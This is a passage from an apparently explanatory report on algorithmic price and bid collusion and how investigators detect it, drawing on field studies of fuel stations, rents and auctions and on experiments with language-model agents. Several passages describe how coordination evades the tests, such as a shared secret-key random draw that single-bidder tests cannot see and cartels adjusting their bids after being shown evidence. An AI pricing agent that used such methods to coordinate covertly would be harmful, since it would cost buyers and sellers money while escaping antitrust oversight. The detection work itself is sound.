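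Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under this ranking model, however accurate the evaluators are, some algorithm has this effect. The loss here is only about 0.5%, and in one of their own examples about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators. Under some other ranking models, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that kind. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that harm can occur without anyone behaving badly than that the harm is usually large. The harm would also be hard to notice, because each firm's own comparison would favour the algorithm.

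### One supplier for several competitors

A shared supplier can link competitors more closely than a shared model can, because the supplier may also hold their data. US authorities and private plaintiffs have argued that competitors delegate their pricing to the same decision-maker when they feed their data into one algorithm and take its advice on prices, according to Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin.

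Even without pooled data, clients of one supplier share a pricing rule, so their prices respond to the same news in the same way. Pooling the data links their prices further. Suppose a landlord has ten empty flats that no competitor knows about. If it set rents alone, it might lower them, and its competitors would find out only as they lost tenants. If all the landlords report their vacancies to one supplier, the software can factor those ten flats into every client's rent on the same day. The clients then respond to information that competitors wouldn't normally share and that an outside analyst can't see.

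How far prices rise depends heavily on what the software maximises. Prices move towards the competitive benchmark if it maximises each client's profit separately, and towards the monopoly price if it maximises their combined profit. An investigator therefore needs to know the software's objective as well as who its clients are.

Oruc objects that in these cases nobody has alleged that competitors spoke to each other, or that a client signed up on condition that its rivals did too. Firms may have bought a good product, and the better the product, the more competitors will choose it. These arguments about intent bear on liability, but they don't show what happened to prices. Xu and colleagues point out that the supplier of a shared model determines how closely its users' bids move together, so the profit could go to the supplier rather than the firms, which may be bidding in good faith.

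### One operator behind several identities

When one operator runs several identities, there is only one decision-maker. The operator can give all the identities the same instructions, or give them different roles so that they don't look alike.

Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for several social media accounts or pages working together in a deceptive operation that relies on fake accounts. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from coordinated behaviour, which means only that accounts act in unusually similar ways. The paper uses the weaker term for accounts active in the 2019 UK election because its data couldn't establish whether they were authentic.

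In some markets, it is lawful and common for one operator to use several identities. On the Ethereum blockchain, firms called builders bid for the right to have their block of transactions added next. Xu and colleagues used two sets of ownership labels to group 40 bidding identities into 23 operators. The auction was about as concentrated as one with 15 equal bidders when each identity was counted separately, but closer to one with four when identities were grouped by operator.

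### Conventions that spread from pair to pair

Contact between systems can also be too slight to amount to an agreement and still lead a whole group to behave alike. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language-model agents play a naming game, a standard experiment on how a group settles on a word:

1. The experiment picks two of 24 agents at random.
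2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order and a record of its last five games, and chooses a letter.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, and they were rewarded only for agreeing with the agent they were paired with. Groups still settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Groups of up to 200 agents also did so.

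Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials, too close to half to indicate a preference. By the third game, the agents chose M 56% of the time, because they did not treat the two letters alike once they had a history. An agent chose M 85% of the time after playing M against Q and then Q against M, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped. Groups then settled on M more often than on Q, which testing a single agent with no memory would not have predicted.

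Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they questioned all took the game to be against one opponent, not in a group. They add that agents repeating a memorised result would have kept to the established letter, but a few agents that always played the other letter could get the rest to switch. The reply makes simple recall of the group result unlikely, but the models may still have learned from training to repeat a choice that worked.

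The share of such committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran a naming game with twelve models, two of which formed no convention. Of the seven with an estimated tipping point, two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%, compared with 21 to 25% for people. An operator with a few accounts might therefore steer one population of agents easily and fail with another. Larger groups aren't necessarily safer. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the majority's pull on each agent stayed stable or grew slightly as groups increased from 20 to 500.

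Flint Ashery and colleagues used a single model within each group and left mixed groups to future work, so their results can't show how much of the agreement came from interaction and how much from sharing a model.

### Shared origin without agreement

Parties to an agreement know about one another, choose to take part, and can respond if one of them breaks it. Firms whose systems share an origin may know nothing about each other. If shared origin is their only link, one firm will not retaliate when another cuts its price, and their behavior should become less closely linked when one of them switches to an unrelated model or supplier. An agreement could survive such a switch, because the parties could keep to it with any software. The distinction is less clear when a firm joins a supplier on condition that its rivals join too, because the firms have then arranged the shared origin.

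Firms that unknowingly share a system can harm others as much as firms that collude. Suppose two firms compete in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Each firm's bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the higher one averages 2/3. If they are always identical, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue whether the firms fixed their bids by phone or unknowingly used the same system. Real deployments are much less alike. At the correlation of 0.053 that Xu and colleagues measured, the seller would lose about 1%.

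## First check: prices, margins and bids against a competitive benchmark

An investigator often starts with nothing but public prices. These can show whether sellers are charging more than competition would allow, and whether the rise coincided with the arrival of automated pricing. The check has six steps:

1. Define the market as the sellers that customers realistically choose between. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, counts a Swedish filling station as part of a duopoly (a market with two sellers) if it has only one competitor within a ten-minute drive.
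2. Estimate what it costs to supply one more unit, and how strongly customers respond to price.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the competitive benchmark.
4. Look for a break, meaning a date when the level or the variability of prices or margins changed abruptly.
5. Compare that date with the date when sellers adopted automated pricing.
6. Compare the change with what happened over the same period in markets where nobody adopted.

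### What the competitive price would be

For a seller with one product, the most profitable price in a single round satisfies

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

Elasticity here is the percentage of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by 1%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024) used elasticities of 4.79 for a typical US apartment building and 1.93 for all such buildings together. The combined elasticity is lower because some tenants who leave one building move to another in the group. If an apartment costs $1,000 a month to supply, competing landlords would charge about $1,264 and a single owner of all the buildings would charge about $2,075. The $2,075 estimate is rougher because elasticity changes with price, and the calculation holds it fixed.

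Both elasticities came from an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. The current version estimates the first at 3.26, which raises the competitive rent to $1,442. A landlord charging that rent would score 0.22 on the collusion index with the old estimates and 0 with the new one.

Costs can be just as uncertain, because some never appear in the accounts. A landlord who lets a flat today gives up the chance of letting it later for more, as an article on the trade site PYMNTS points out. An investigator who leaves the value of that chance out of the costs will overstate the landlord's margin.

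Looking for a break avoids part of this problem. If an investigator overestimates a station's costs by 3 cents a litre every month, the estimated margins will all be 3 cents too low, but the estimated changes in margin will still be correct.

Price variability is a less reliable sign of collusion when sellers are automated. Cartel members may avoid changing their prices in case the others mistake a change for undercutting, so prices that stay flat while costs move are a traditional warning sign. But software can make prices more variable. Friberg found that Swedish stations changed prices much more often, and had somewhat lower margins, after they adopted AI pricing. Steady prices can also come from inertia, as with Lee's Gemini sellers. A sudden change in variability may therefore be better evidence of when a seller adopted software than of collusion.

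### German filling stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used such breaks to find out which German filling stations had adopted pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. Stations' prices are public in Germany, but their choice of software is not. In a summary with the same title, two of the study's authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), list the four features of each station's pricing that the study tracked:

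- how many times a day the price changed
- how quickly it responded to a competitor's change
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each feature, Assad and colleagues found the week that best split a station's record into before and after periods. They counted the station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two features fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

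Coincidence alone could produce many such matches. If the four breaks fell at random over three years, two or more would lie within four weeks of each other at roughly a quarter of stations. The method is credible because most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available. Wrongly labelled stations would also tend to hide an effect on margins, because they make adopters look more like non-adopters.

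Adopters may also have had high margins already. If adopters' margins rose from 10 to 11 cents a litre while other stations' rose from 7 to 8, adopters would end up 3 cents ahead, but none of that gap would be due to the software. Comparing changes instead of levels solves this problem, but it does not help when a station buys software because a new road is bringing it customers, since its margin might have grown anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's decision is unlikely to depend on conditions around one station. This method would not help if the brands that promoted the software changed something else across all their stations at the same time.

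Clark and Ershov estimate by this method that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. The comparison between kinds of market is more informative. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, but didn't rise if only some did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise would add about 3 cents to the price. In an earlier working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated increases of 9% on average and 28% in duopolies where both stations adopted, so the pattern is more certain than the size of the effect.

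Better forecasting alone should also have helped stations with no competitor and stations whose competitor still set prices by hand, but neither kind gained. The extra margin must have something to do with how the adopters' prices affected each other.

It is harder to say whether that amounts to collusion in Harrington's sense. Where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with one of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishment. The finding is partly circular, because speed of response was one of the features used to identify adopters. A competitive seller may also match a price cut. According to Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, software that commits a seller to reacting to its rivals can raise prices above the competitive level without collusion.

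A price history records how systems behaved in the situations that arose, but not what they would have done in others (Eschenbaum and Meylahn 2026, *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*). More price data of the same kind therefore won't settle whether the systems are coordinating.

Assad and colleagues also did not know whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, so a shared supplier is another possible explanation besides learned responses.

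The lower margins Friberg found in Sweden may not be counter-evidence. Friberg had an advantage over the German study in having detailed records of which station used which algorithm and when, but only a handful of stations used AI, so few of them can have faced a competitor that also did. In Germany, stations that adopted AI when their competitors had not gained nothing either.

### Rents in recessions and recoveries

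Calder-Wang and Kim studied a market where better forecasting is a more serious rival explanation. They used yearly data on rents and occupancy in professionally managed apartment buildings across 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The data covered about 37,000 buildings by the final year. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social-media profiles to identify which management companies used pricing software. By 2019, managers had adopted it for about a quarter of the buildings. Nearly all of these used RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a competing product that RealPage bought in 2017.

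Such software could change rents in two ways. It could respond to changes in demand sooner than a manager would, or it could set rents that maximise its users' combined profit. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each would look like in the data:

| Comparison | If software responds faster | If software maximises combined profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and other buildings in a recession | Adopters have lower rents and fewer empty flats | Adopters have higher rents and more empty flats | Lower rents, fewer empty flats |
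| Adopters and other buildings in a recovery | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |
| Adopters with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, more empty flats | Higher rents, more empty flats |

Responding faster to demand can explain why adopters' rents rose more in the recovery. When demand picked up, landlords without software were slow to raise rents and filled their buildings, while adopters raised rents promptly and accepted more vacancies. A researcher looking only at 2014 to 2016 could easily have mistaken this for a cartel. But in the recession, adopters charged less than their neighbours, which combined profit maximisation doesn't predict. To check that adopters' buildings weren't simply unusual, Calder-Wang and Kim also predicted each building's adoption from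 how common the software was in the other cities where its management company operated, and they found the same pattern.

The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests that the software also coordinated rents. A surge in local demand is an unlikely explanation for the higher rents, since it would also have filled the buildings. But local costs may have risen, leading landlords to raise rents and lose tenants, and data on rents and occupancy alone can't rule that out.

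Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and tested the two explanations against each other. Each explanation implies a markup for every building, and subtracting it from the rent gives the building's implied cost. If two buildings are identical but only one has similar buildings nearby, the isolated one can charge more because its tenants have fewer alternatives, but it shouldn't cost more to run. If an explanation implies that it does, its markups are probably wrong.

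For 2009 to 2017, this test favoured a model in which users of the same software maximised their combined profits over one in which each maximised its own. The test statistic was 2.93 for RealPage's users and 2.67 for LRO's, where values above 1.96 are statistically significant. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the merged company's users in 2018 and 2019, the comparison with full coordination was inconclusive, with a statistic of 1.48. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the effect of coordination in 2019 at about $25 a month per flat. Across the roughly 4.2 million US flats using the software, that is about $1.26 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion they report.

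The test shows which of two explanations fits better, but both could be wrong. Its static model leaves out the value of keeping a flat free for a later tenant. Sharing information may also change the rents landlords charge even if each still maximises its own profit, as Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They propose working out which costs could explain the observed rents under any assumption about what landlords knew. Only rents that no plausible cost could explain would then point to a threat of punishment.

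Better forecasting and collusion can also occur together. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”*, cite a study by O'Connor and Wilson in which better demand data help cartel members distinguish a fall in demand from secret undercutting. They can also use the same data to see when undercutting would be most profitable, so the overall effect on customers is ambiguous.

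### Harrington's test for an agreement to adopt

When competitors that use the same supplier's software charge high prices, a narrower question is whether they agreed to adopt it. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* summarises a test for this proposed by Harrington. The test relies on the fact that the supplier would design its software differently if there were an agreement.

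Without an agreement, the supplier has to persuade each firm separately, so it has good reason to maximise that firm's profit. The test then predicts that adopters' prices won't depend on how many rivals have adopted, and that adopters and non-adopters will charge the same on average. With an agreement, the software can maximise the adopters' combined profit. Each new adopter makes a high price more profitable, because more of the customers who leave one adopter go to another. Prices should then rise with the share of adopters, and adopters should charge more on average than non-adopters.

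The Council of Economic Advisers' elasticities give a rough idea of the first effect. The Council assumed that the relevant elasticity falls from 4.79 towards 1.93 in proportion to the share of flats using the software. The rent on the flat that costs $1,000 to supply would then rise from $1,264 when almost no flats use the software to $1,325 when a quarter do and $1,424 when half do.

Both field studies fit the prediction that prices rise with adoption. The prediction that adopters charge more is harder to test with the rental data, because adopters charged more than other landlords in the recovery but less in the recession. An investigator would need to average rents over a whole business cycle before comparing the two groups.

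Either pattern can also appear without an agreement. Adopting buildings tend to be newer and taller and to have more luxury amenities, so they would charge more anyway. A software error can also make prices rise with adoption, and Calder-Wang and Kim mention one that might do so. If the software estimates demand by changing rents at several neighbouring buildings at once, few tenants will leave, because the alternatives have become more expensive too. The software will then underestimate how much tenants care about price and recommend higher rents. This error is likely to grow as more neighbours use the software. Harrington's test is therefore best used as a screen or alongside other evidence, as *Economic Policy* suggests. That evidence might include documents of the kind that lawsuits against RealPage can uncover.

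### Gaps between bids

Investigators need only a rough idea of costs to run one check on auction records. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) examined Japanese public contracts, which go to the lowest bidder. They found that winning bids were often isolated, with few losing bids just above them.

Suppose a firm bids $100,000 in each of 100 auctions and wins 25. The next-lowest bid was below $102,000 in only one of those 25. If the firm had bid $102,000 every time, it would have lost that contract and earned $2,000 more on each of the other 24, or $48,000 in total. The higher bid would have been more profitable unless the firm made more than $48,000 on the lost contract, which would require a cost below $52,000. If an engineer is confident that the work costs at least $70,000, the firm was not maximising its profit from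 these auctions.

Normally, more competitors' bids would fall in that gap. If this had happened on six of the 25 contracts, bidding higher would have earned the firm $38,000 more on the other 19 but lost it the profit on those six. At a cost of $90,000 per contract, the lost profit would have been $60,000, so the firm would have been right not to raise its bids.

This reasoning holds whatever the firm knew about its rivals. If it chose every bid well, it couldn't have gained on average by raising them all by the same percentage. A cartel has a reason to leave a gap, since members who are supposed to lose can bid well above the chosen winner to make sure it gets the contract.

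But the screen detects any failure to maximise current profit, whatever the cause. A program that is still learning could fail it, as could a language model that settles on a bid and rarely changes it. A cartel can also pass the screen by placing a few losing bids close to the winning one. Xu and colleagues prove that tests on one bidder's prices can miss coordination altogether, so an investigator also has to compare the bidders with each other.

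## Second check: whether systems move together more than public information explains

Suppose that two people in separate rooms each roll a die every minute and write down the result. If they secretly watch the same die instead, each record still looks like that of a fair die, and only someone who compares the two records will notice anything. Bidding and pricing systems can coordinate in the same way, with each one behaving like a competitor when looked at alone. An investigator can check for this using only public behaviour:

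1. For each system, fit a model that predicts its price or bid from public information, such as costs and demand.
2. Subtract the prediction from what the system actually did, which leaves the residual.
3. For each pair of systems, correlate the residuals over the occasions when both acted.
4. Correct for the number of pairs tested.
5. Put pairs known to be independent through the same steps, and flag only pairs whose correlation is clearly stronger than theirs.

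A flagged pair is linked in some way that the model doesn't explain. The correlation alone can't show which of the four routes links the two systems, or whether the analyst left something out of the model.

### Two tests from road repairs

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, developed two tests of this kind for road-sealing contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota, which went to the lowest bidder. They assumed that each firm knows its own costs but not its rivals', and that the private parts of these costs are unrelated. If the firms compete, their bids should then have two properties:

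- Conditional independence: once an analyst has accounted for the cost information that all the firms can see, one firm's bid says nothing about another's.
- Exchangeability: only costs matter, not identities, so two firms that swapped costs would also swap bids.

Colluding firms can violate conditional independence because they settle their bids together. They can also violate exchangeability, because a firm that isn't really competing with a partner may ignore the partner's costs (Harrington 2004, *Detecting Cartels*). It has no need to bid lower just because the partner's depot is close to the site.

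Bajari and Ye divided each bid by the government engineer's cost estimate. They predicted this ratio from the firm's distance to the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state, and the distance and capacity of its rivals. A firm with no spare capacity bid higher than an idle firm by about 17% of the estimate. If the model predicts a ratio of 1.05 and the firm bids 1.12, the residual is 0.07.

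Of the 23 pairs of large firms that had bid on at least four of the same contracts, four failed the independence test at the 5% level. Bajari and Ye set three of these aside because the firms rarely bid against each other. For the remaining pair, firms 2 and 4, the residuals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 contracts. Firms 2 and 5, whose owners had been in trouble for rigging bids in the same market in the 1980s, passed the independence test but failed the exchangeability test.

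A negative correlation can be as suspicious as a positive one. If two firms take turns winning, and the one due to lose deliberately bids high, one firm's residual will be high when the other's is low.

Some of the −0.52 may come from the method, however. Bajari and Ye's model has a separate term for each contract, which absorbs anything that raised or lowered all the bids on it. This forces the residuals on each contract to add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative. With three equally variable bidders, the most common number in this market, the residuals would correlate at about −0.5 even if the bids were independent. Two other pairs that met about as often had correlations of only −0.15 and −0.19, so it is unclear how much the method contributed here. But its possible effect is a good reason to compare a result with what independent bidders would produce under the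 same model, rather than with zero.

Leaving out a variable can also make honest firms fail the test. Bajari and Ye's first version left out experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately pointed out that it helps to know a state's regulations. Bajari and Ye also warn that two firms that always use the same subcontractor's quote would have correlated residuals without colluding. So would two AI systems that buy the same demand forecast.

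Bajari and Ye calculated the profit margins that competition and collusion would each imply for the flagged firms, and compared these with what two industry veterans considered plausible. Competition fitted far better, so they didn't conclude that the firms were colluding. Harrington calls the initial flagging screening and the follow-up verification. Testing for residual correlation is a form of screening. It isn't a safe test in Chassang and Ortner's sense, because competitive firms can fail it if their costs don't fit its assumptions.

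The exchangeability test is probably less useful for AI systems than for construction firms. Lee's experiment showed that different language models can set different prices when given the same costs and instructions. Honest sellers could therefore fail the test just because they use different models, while sellers that share a model would tend to pass.

### Correcting for the number of pairs

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Thirty-nine bidders make 741 pairs (39 × 38 ÷ 2), and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 37 of them even if every bidder were independent.

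The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs. With 741 pairs, a pair is flagged only if chance would produce a correlation as strong as its own no more than about once in 15,000 tries. This keeps the probability of even one false flag below 5%. Among Bajari and Ye's 23 pairs, about one should fail by chance at the uncorrected threshold. Two of the four failures remain after the correction. One is firms 2 and 4, and the other is firms 1 and 2, which Bajari and Ye had set aside because they met on only 15 contracts.

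The correction makes real coordination harder to detect. With 1,000 shared rounds, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough to flag a pair tested alone, but a pair tested as one of 741 needs about 0.13. Xu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same language model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, an investigator would need about 2,800 shared rounds when testing a single pair and about 8,300 when testing all 741. Narrowing the list of pairs beforehand, for instance to firms known to use the same supplier, reduces the number of rounds needed.

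These figures assume that each round adds new information. If a seller changes its price once a week, hourly data will repeat the same residual many times. Counting every hour as a separate observation would make chance correlations look significant.

### A cartel that mostly passed

Testing these methods properly requires a market where the colluders are already known. *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) uses a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino. From 1999 to 2005, every firm in the local market took part, and the cartel rigged every contract. Members had to attend weekly meetings to decide who would win and what everyone would bid. When the cartel ended, prices fell to 25–30% below the engineers' estimates.

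All the pairs should have failed, but 89% passed the independence test and 68% passed the exchangeability test. The independence test therefore flagged 11% of colluding pairs, not much more than the 5% it should flag among honest ones. The cartel's rules may explain why, since bids made under them still reflected the members' costs. Members had to calculate a bid before each meeting, and those chosen to lose had to be able to justify every item in it. If a calculated bid was too low, they raised it.

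Imhof got a much higher failure rate, 69%, by using only contracts that one firm of the pair won and the other bid on and lost. But this selection can itself create a correlation. The winner's bid is the lowest on the contract and the other firm's is higher, so low residuals in one firm tend to go with higher ones in the other even if both are honest. An investigator would need to apply the same selection to competitive bids before relying on a figure like this.

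Bajari and Ye pointed out that a cartel including every firm could pass both tests if each member worked out its competitive bid and multiplied it by 1.1. The first check, against a competitive benchmark, could still catch such a cartel if the investigator knew costs well enough to notice a 10% markup.

Smaller groups can also avoid detection. *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion* (Schurter, 2023) shows that if colluders always bid as though they were seriously competing against the outsiders, both tests flag them no more often than honest firms. Schurter instead examines how a firm's bids change when competition increases for reasons unrelated to the item's value, such as a new bidder becoming eligible. In timber auctions in British Columbia, he found four firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition, and estimated that collusion reduced revenue at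 a typical auction by 6.6%.

Colluders may also adapt once they know about a test. In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) showed some Japanese firms evidence of their own bid-rigging. The firms then changed their bids enough to pass the test, but apparently kept colluding.

### Coordination at competitive prices

Xu and colleagues' July 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, covers the opposite case, in which each bidder's own bids look competitive and only the relationship between them reveals the coordination. In the earlier example of two bidders whose bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller received 2/3 on average from independent bids and 1/2 from identical ones. If the two bids always add up to 1, so that one bidder bids 0.3 when the other bids 0.7, the higher bid is always between 1/2 and 1 and averages 3/4.

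Each bidder's bids average 1/2 and have the same spread in all three cases, so the seller can lose revenue even though neither bidder has lowered its average bid.

A negative correlation was the suspicious sign in the road contracts because a construction cartel's chosen loser deliberately bids too high, which changes its own distribution of bids. In the case of opposite bids, the distributions stay fixed, and taking turns bidding high only helps the seller. An investigator who doesn't know how a group coordinates should therefore test for both positive and negative correlation.

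Xu and colleagues' proof that single-bidder tests can't detect this conduct is short:

1. Split each bid into a part that public information explains and a random remainder.
2. Let the coordinated bidders take their remainders from a shared random draw, scaled so that each bidder's remainder has the same distribution as before. Make a new draw every round.
3. Each bidder's complete history then has the same probabilities as that of an independent bidder, including any patterns over time.
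4. A test that sees only this history therefore flags the bidder exactly as often as it would flag an independent one.

A test that examines one system at a time is as likely to flag coordination when there is none as when there is some, however much data it has. In a simulation with eight bidders, two of which were coordinated, single-bidder tests did no better than chance, while a test of pairs could detect the link every time.

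The bidders don't need to exchange messages to obtain the shared draw. They could agree on a secret key once and combine it with each round's public number, so that each calculates the same random value on its own. Two copies of one language model might come close to this without any plan, because they process the same public data in similar ways.

The proof assumes that the shared signal is drawn anew each round. If the signal carries over between rounds, it leaves a pattern in each bidder's own record. When half of it carries over, for example, consecutive residuals correlate at 0.40, which a single-bidder test can detect. The proof also covers only bidders who keep their own distributions unchanged, so a group that also lowers its bids can still fail the first check. Xu and colleagues argue that the third check, for swap regret, can miss this conduct too.

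Coordination that reduces the seller's revenue does not always increase the bidders' profit. If an outsider always bids 0.9 and two coordinated bidders each value the item at 1, making their bids identical almost halves their combined profit, from 0.0093 to 0.0050, because they win less often. In the simulations where the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, coordination raised the bidders' combined profit in every set-up that Xu and colleagues tried.

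### How strongly language models are linked

Xu and colleagues tested whether language models produce such a link without anyone arranging it. They gave three different prompts to each of 20 models from 19 developers, creating 60 agents that all bid on the same 200 simulated orders. They repeated the test at five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

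The residual correlation depended heavily on how much the analyst knew about the orders. At a temperature of 0.3, agents on the same model had a residual correlation of 0.110 when the analyst used only two of the six features that described an order. It fell to 0.059 with all six features, and to 0.053 with a more flexible model of how they combine. About half of the correlation in the two-feature analysis was therefore a common response to public information that the analysis had missed. The table shows the results of the most flexible analysis at each temperature.

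| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

The average same-model correlation of 0.053 at a temperature of 0.3 is the only same-model result whose interval excludes zero, and it holds after correcting for testing five temperatures. For individual developers, the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, so sharing a model doesn't always link two bidders.

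The correlation declined as the temperature rose, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could therefore require a higher temperature. But the spread of the bids also rose, from 10.1 to 18.1, and firms may not want their agents to bid more erratically.

The link is weak even at low temperatures, and it may differ in current systems. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small version of Llama 3.1, all far behind the strongest models of 2026. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but this may not hold for bids.

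### How strongly innocent bidders can be linked

Setting the threshold from independent pairs matters most when honest bidders are already linked. Xu and colleagues measured such links in Ethereum's auctions for blocks of transactions, using 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days. Only 164 of the 741 possible pairs of builders had bid in at least 1,000 of the same rounds.

Shuffling the rounds, which destroys any real link between two bidders, showed what correlations chance alone would produce. After a correction for the number of pairs, a correlation of about 0.09 would have been enough to flag a pair. But in the real data, the top 5% of pairs had correlations above 0.91, so that threshold would have flagged many pairs that nobody had shown to be colluding.

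Many of the highest correlations came from single operators bidding under several identities. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs that ownership labels attributed to one operator, the correlation threshold needed for a 5% false-positive rate was still 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted bids at the same time, it fell to 0.50. They call this threshold a floor because coordination below it would go undetected.

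More data doesn't lower the floor. For the 55 pairs with the most shared rounds, Xu and colleagues calculated the level that 5% of pairs exceeded, using different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds used | Real data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

The shuffled correlations shrink because chance averages out over many rounds, while the real ones barely change because the bidders are linked, whatever the reason. Trying to remove common influences statistically didn't help much either. After Xu and colleagues took out the five strongest patterns the builders shared, the level in the real data was still 0.825.

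This could leave a good deal of coordination undetected. Xu and colleagues estimate that two bidders whose residuals correlated at 0.50 would take about 0.5% of the seller's revenue, and five such bidders would take 4.6%.

The 0.50 threshold is uncertain. It is too high if some of the remaining pairs were colluding. Removing pairs that bid at the same time assumes that they share equipment, and if some of the removed pairs are genuine competitors, the threshold is too low.

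The builders don't run language models, so the auction data can't show how often AI agents coordinate. The two experiments together show why a threshold from one market can't simply be applied to another. The average correlation among language-model agents that didn't share a model was practically zero, so an investigator with enough rounds could hope to detect a correlation of 0.053, but one of that size would be undetectable on Ethereum.

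### Counting decision-makers

The Ethereum data also show why a high correlation can't distinguish a conspiracy from lawful common ownership. Five pairs of identities each belonged to a single operator. Bids within these pairs correlated at up to 0.992, and the two identities in a pair almost never took the top bid from each other, so a screen for collusion would flag these pairs first.

Xu and colleagues therefore propose that regulators ask how many independent decision-makers a market contains. A regulator could start from ownership records, then use residual correlation to find identities missing from them. On one day of data, a correlation threshold of 0.80 flagged 23 of the 24 pairs known to share an operator and 5.4% of the other pairs. Some of those other pairs may also share an operator, since the labels covered only 24 of that day's 48 builders.

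Grouping identities by ownership label had already reduced the number of bidders in the auction from the equivalent of 15 equal bidders to about 4.4. Also grouping builders whose residuals moved together lowered it to 3.6.

However, correlation is a poor substitute for the records. Used alone, it raised measured concentration by 42% to 143%, depending on the threshold and on how many shared rounds a pair needed. At a threshold of 0.90, it separated one operator's five identities and merged two operators that the labels listed as separate. The 24 known pairs came from only six operators, so the method's accuracy elsewhere is uncertain. The labels also depend on winning blocks, so a builder who never won can't be labeled.

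Counting does not require proof of an agreement, and would be useful where a regulator mainly needs to know whether a market that appears to have many bidders really does. It would not show whether two linked firms had broken the law. It could also miss separate firms that share a language model, because a correlation of 0.053 is far too weak to group them under any of these thresholds.

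## Third check: whether a system's own record shows profit it kept passing up

An investigator with one seller's records can run this check without data from the seller's rivals. Suppose again that two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price, and that either could earn 15 by undercutting the other. A seller that keeps the high price for hundreds of rounds passes up 5 each round, and its records can show this whatever the seller's reason for not undercutting.

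Hartline, Long and Zhang built an audit on this idea in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They call a seller competitive if its prices come close to the most profitable response to the market it faced, with its rivals' prices held as they were. The calculation deliberately leaves out retaliation. Undercutting might have started a price war and cost the seller more than it gained, but a seller that holds back for that reason is colluding in Harrington's sense. The calculation also flags a program stuck at a high price because it never learned what undercutting would earn, so the investigator doesn't have to determine which of the two happened.

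### Swap regret

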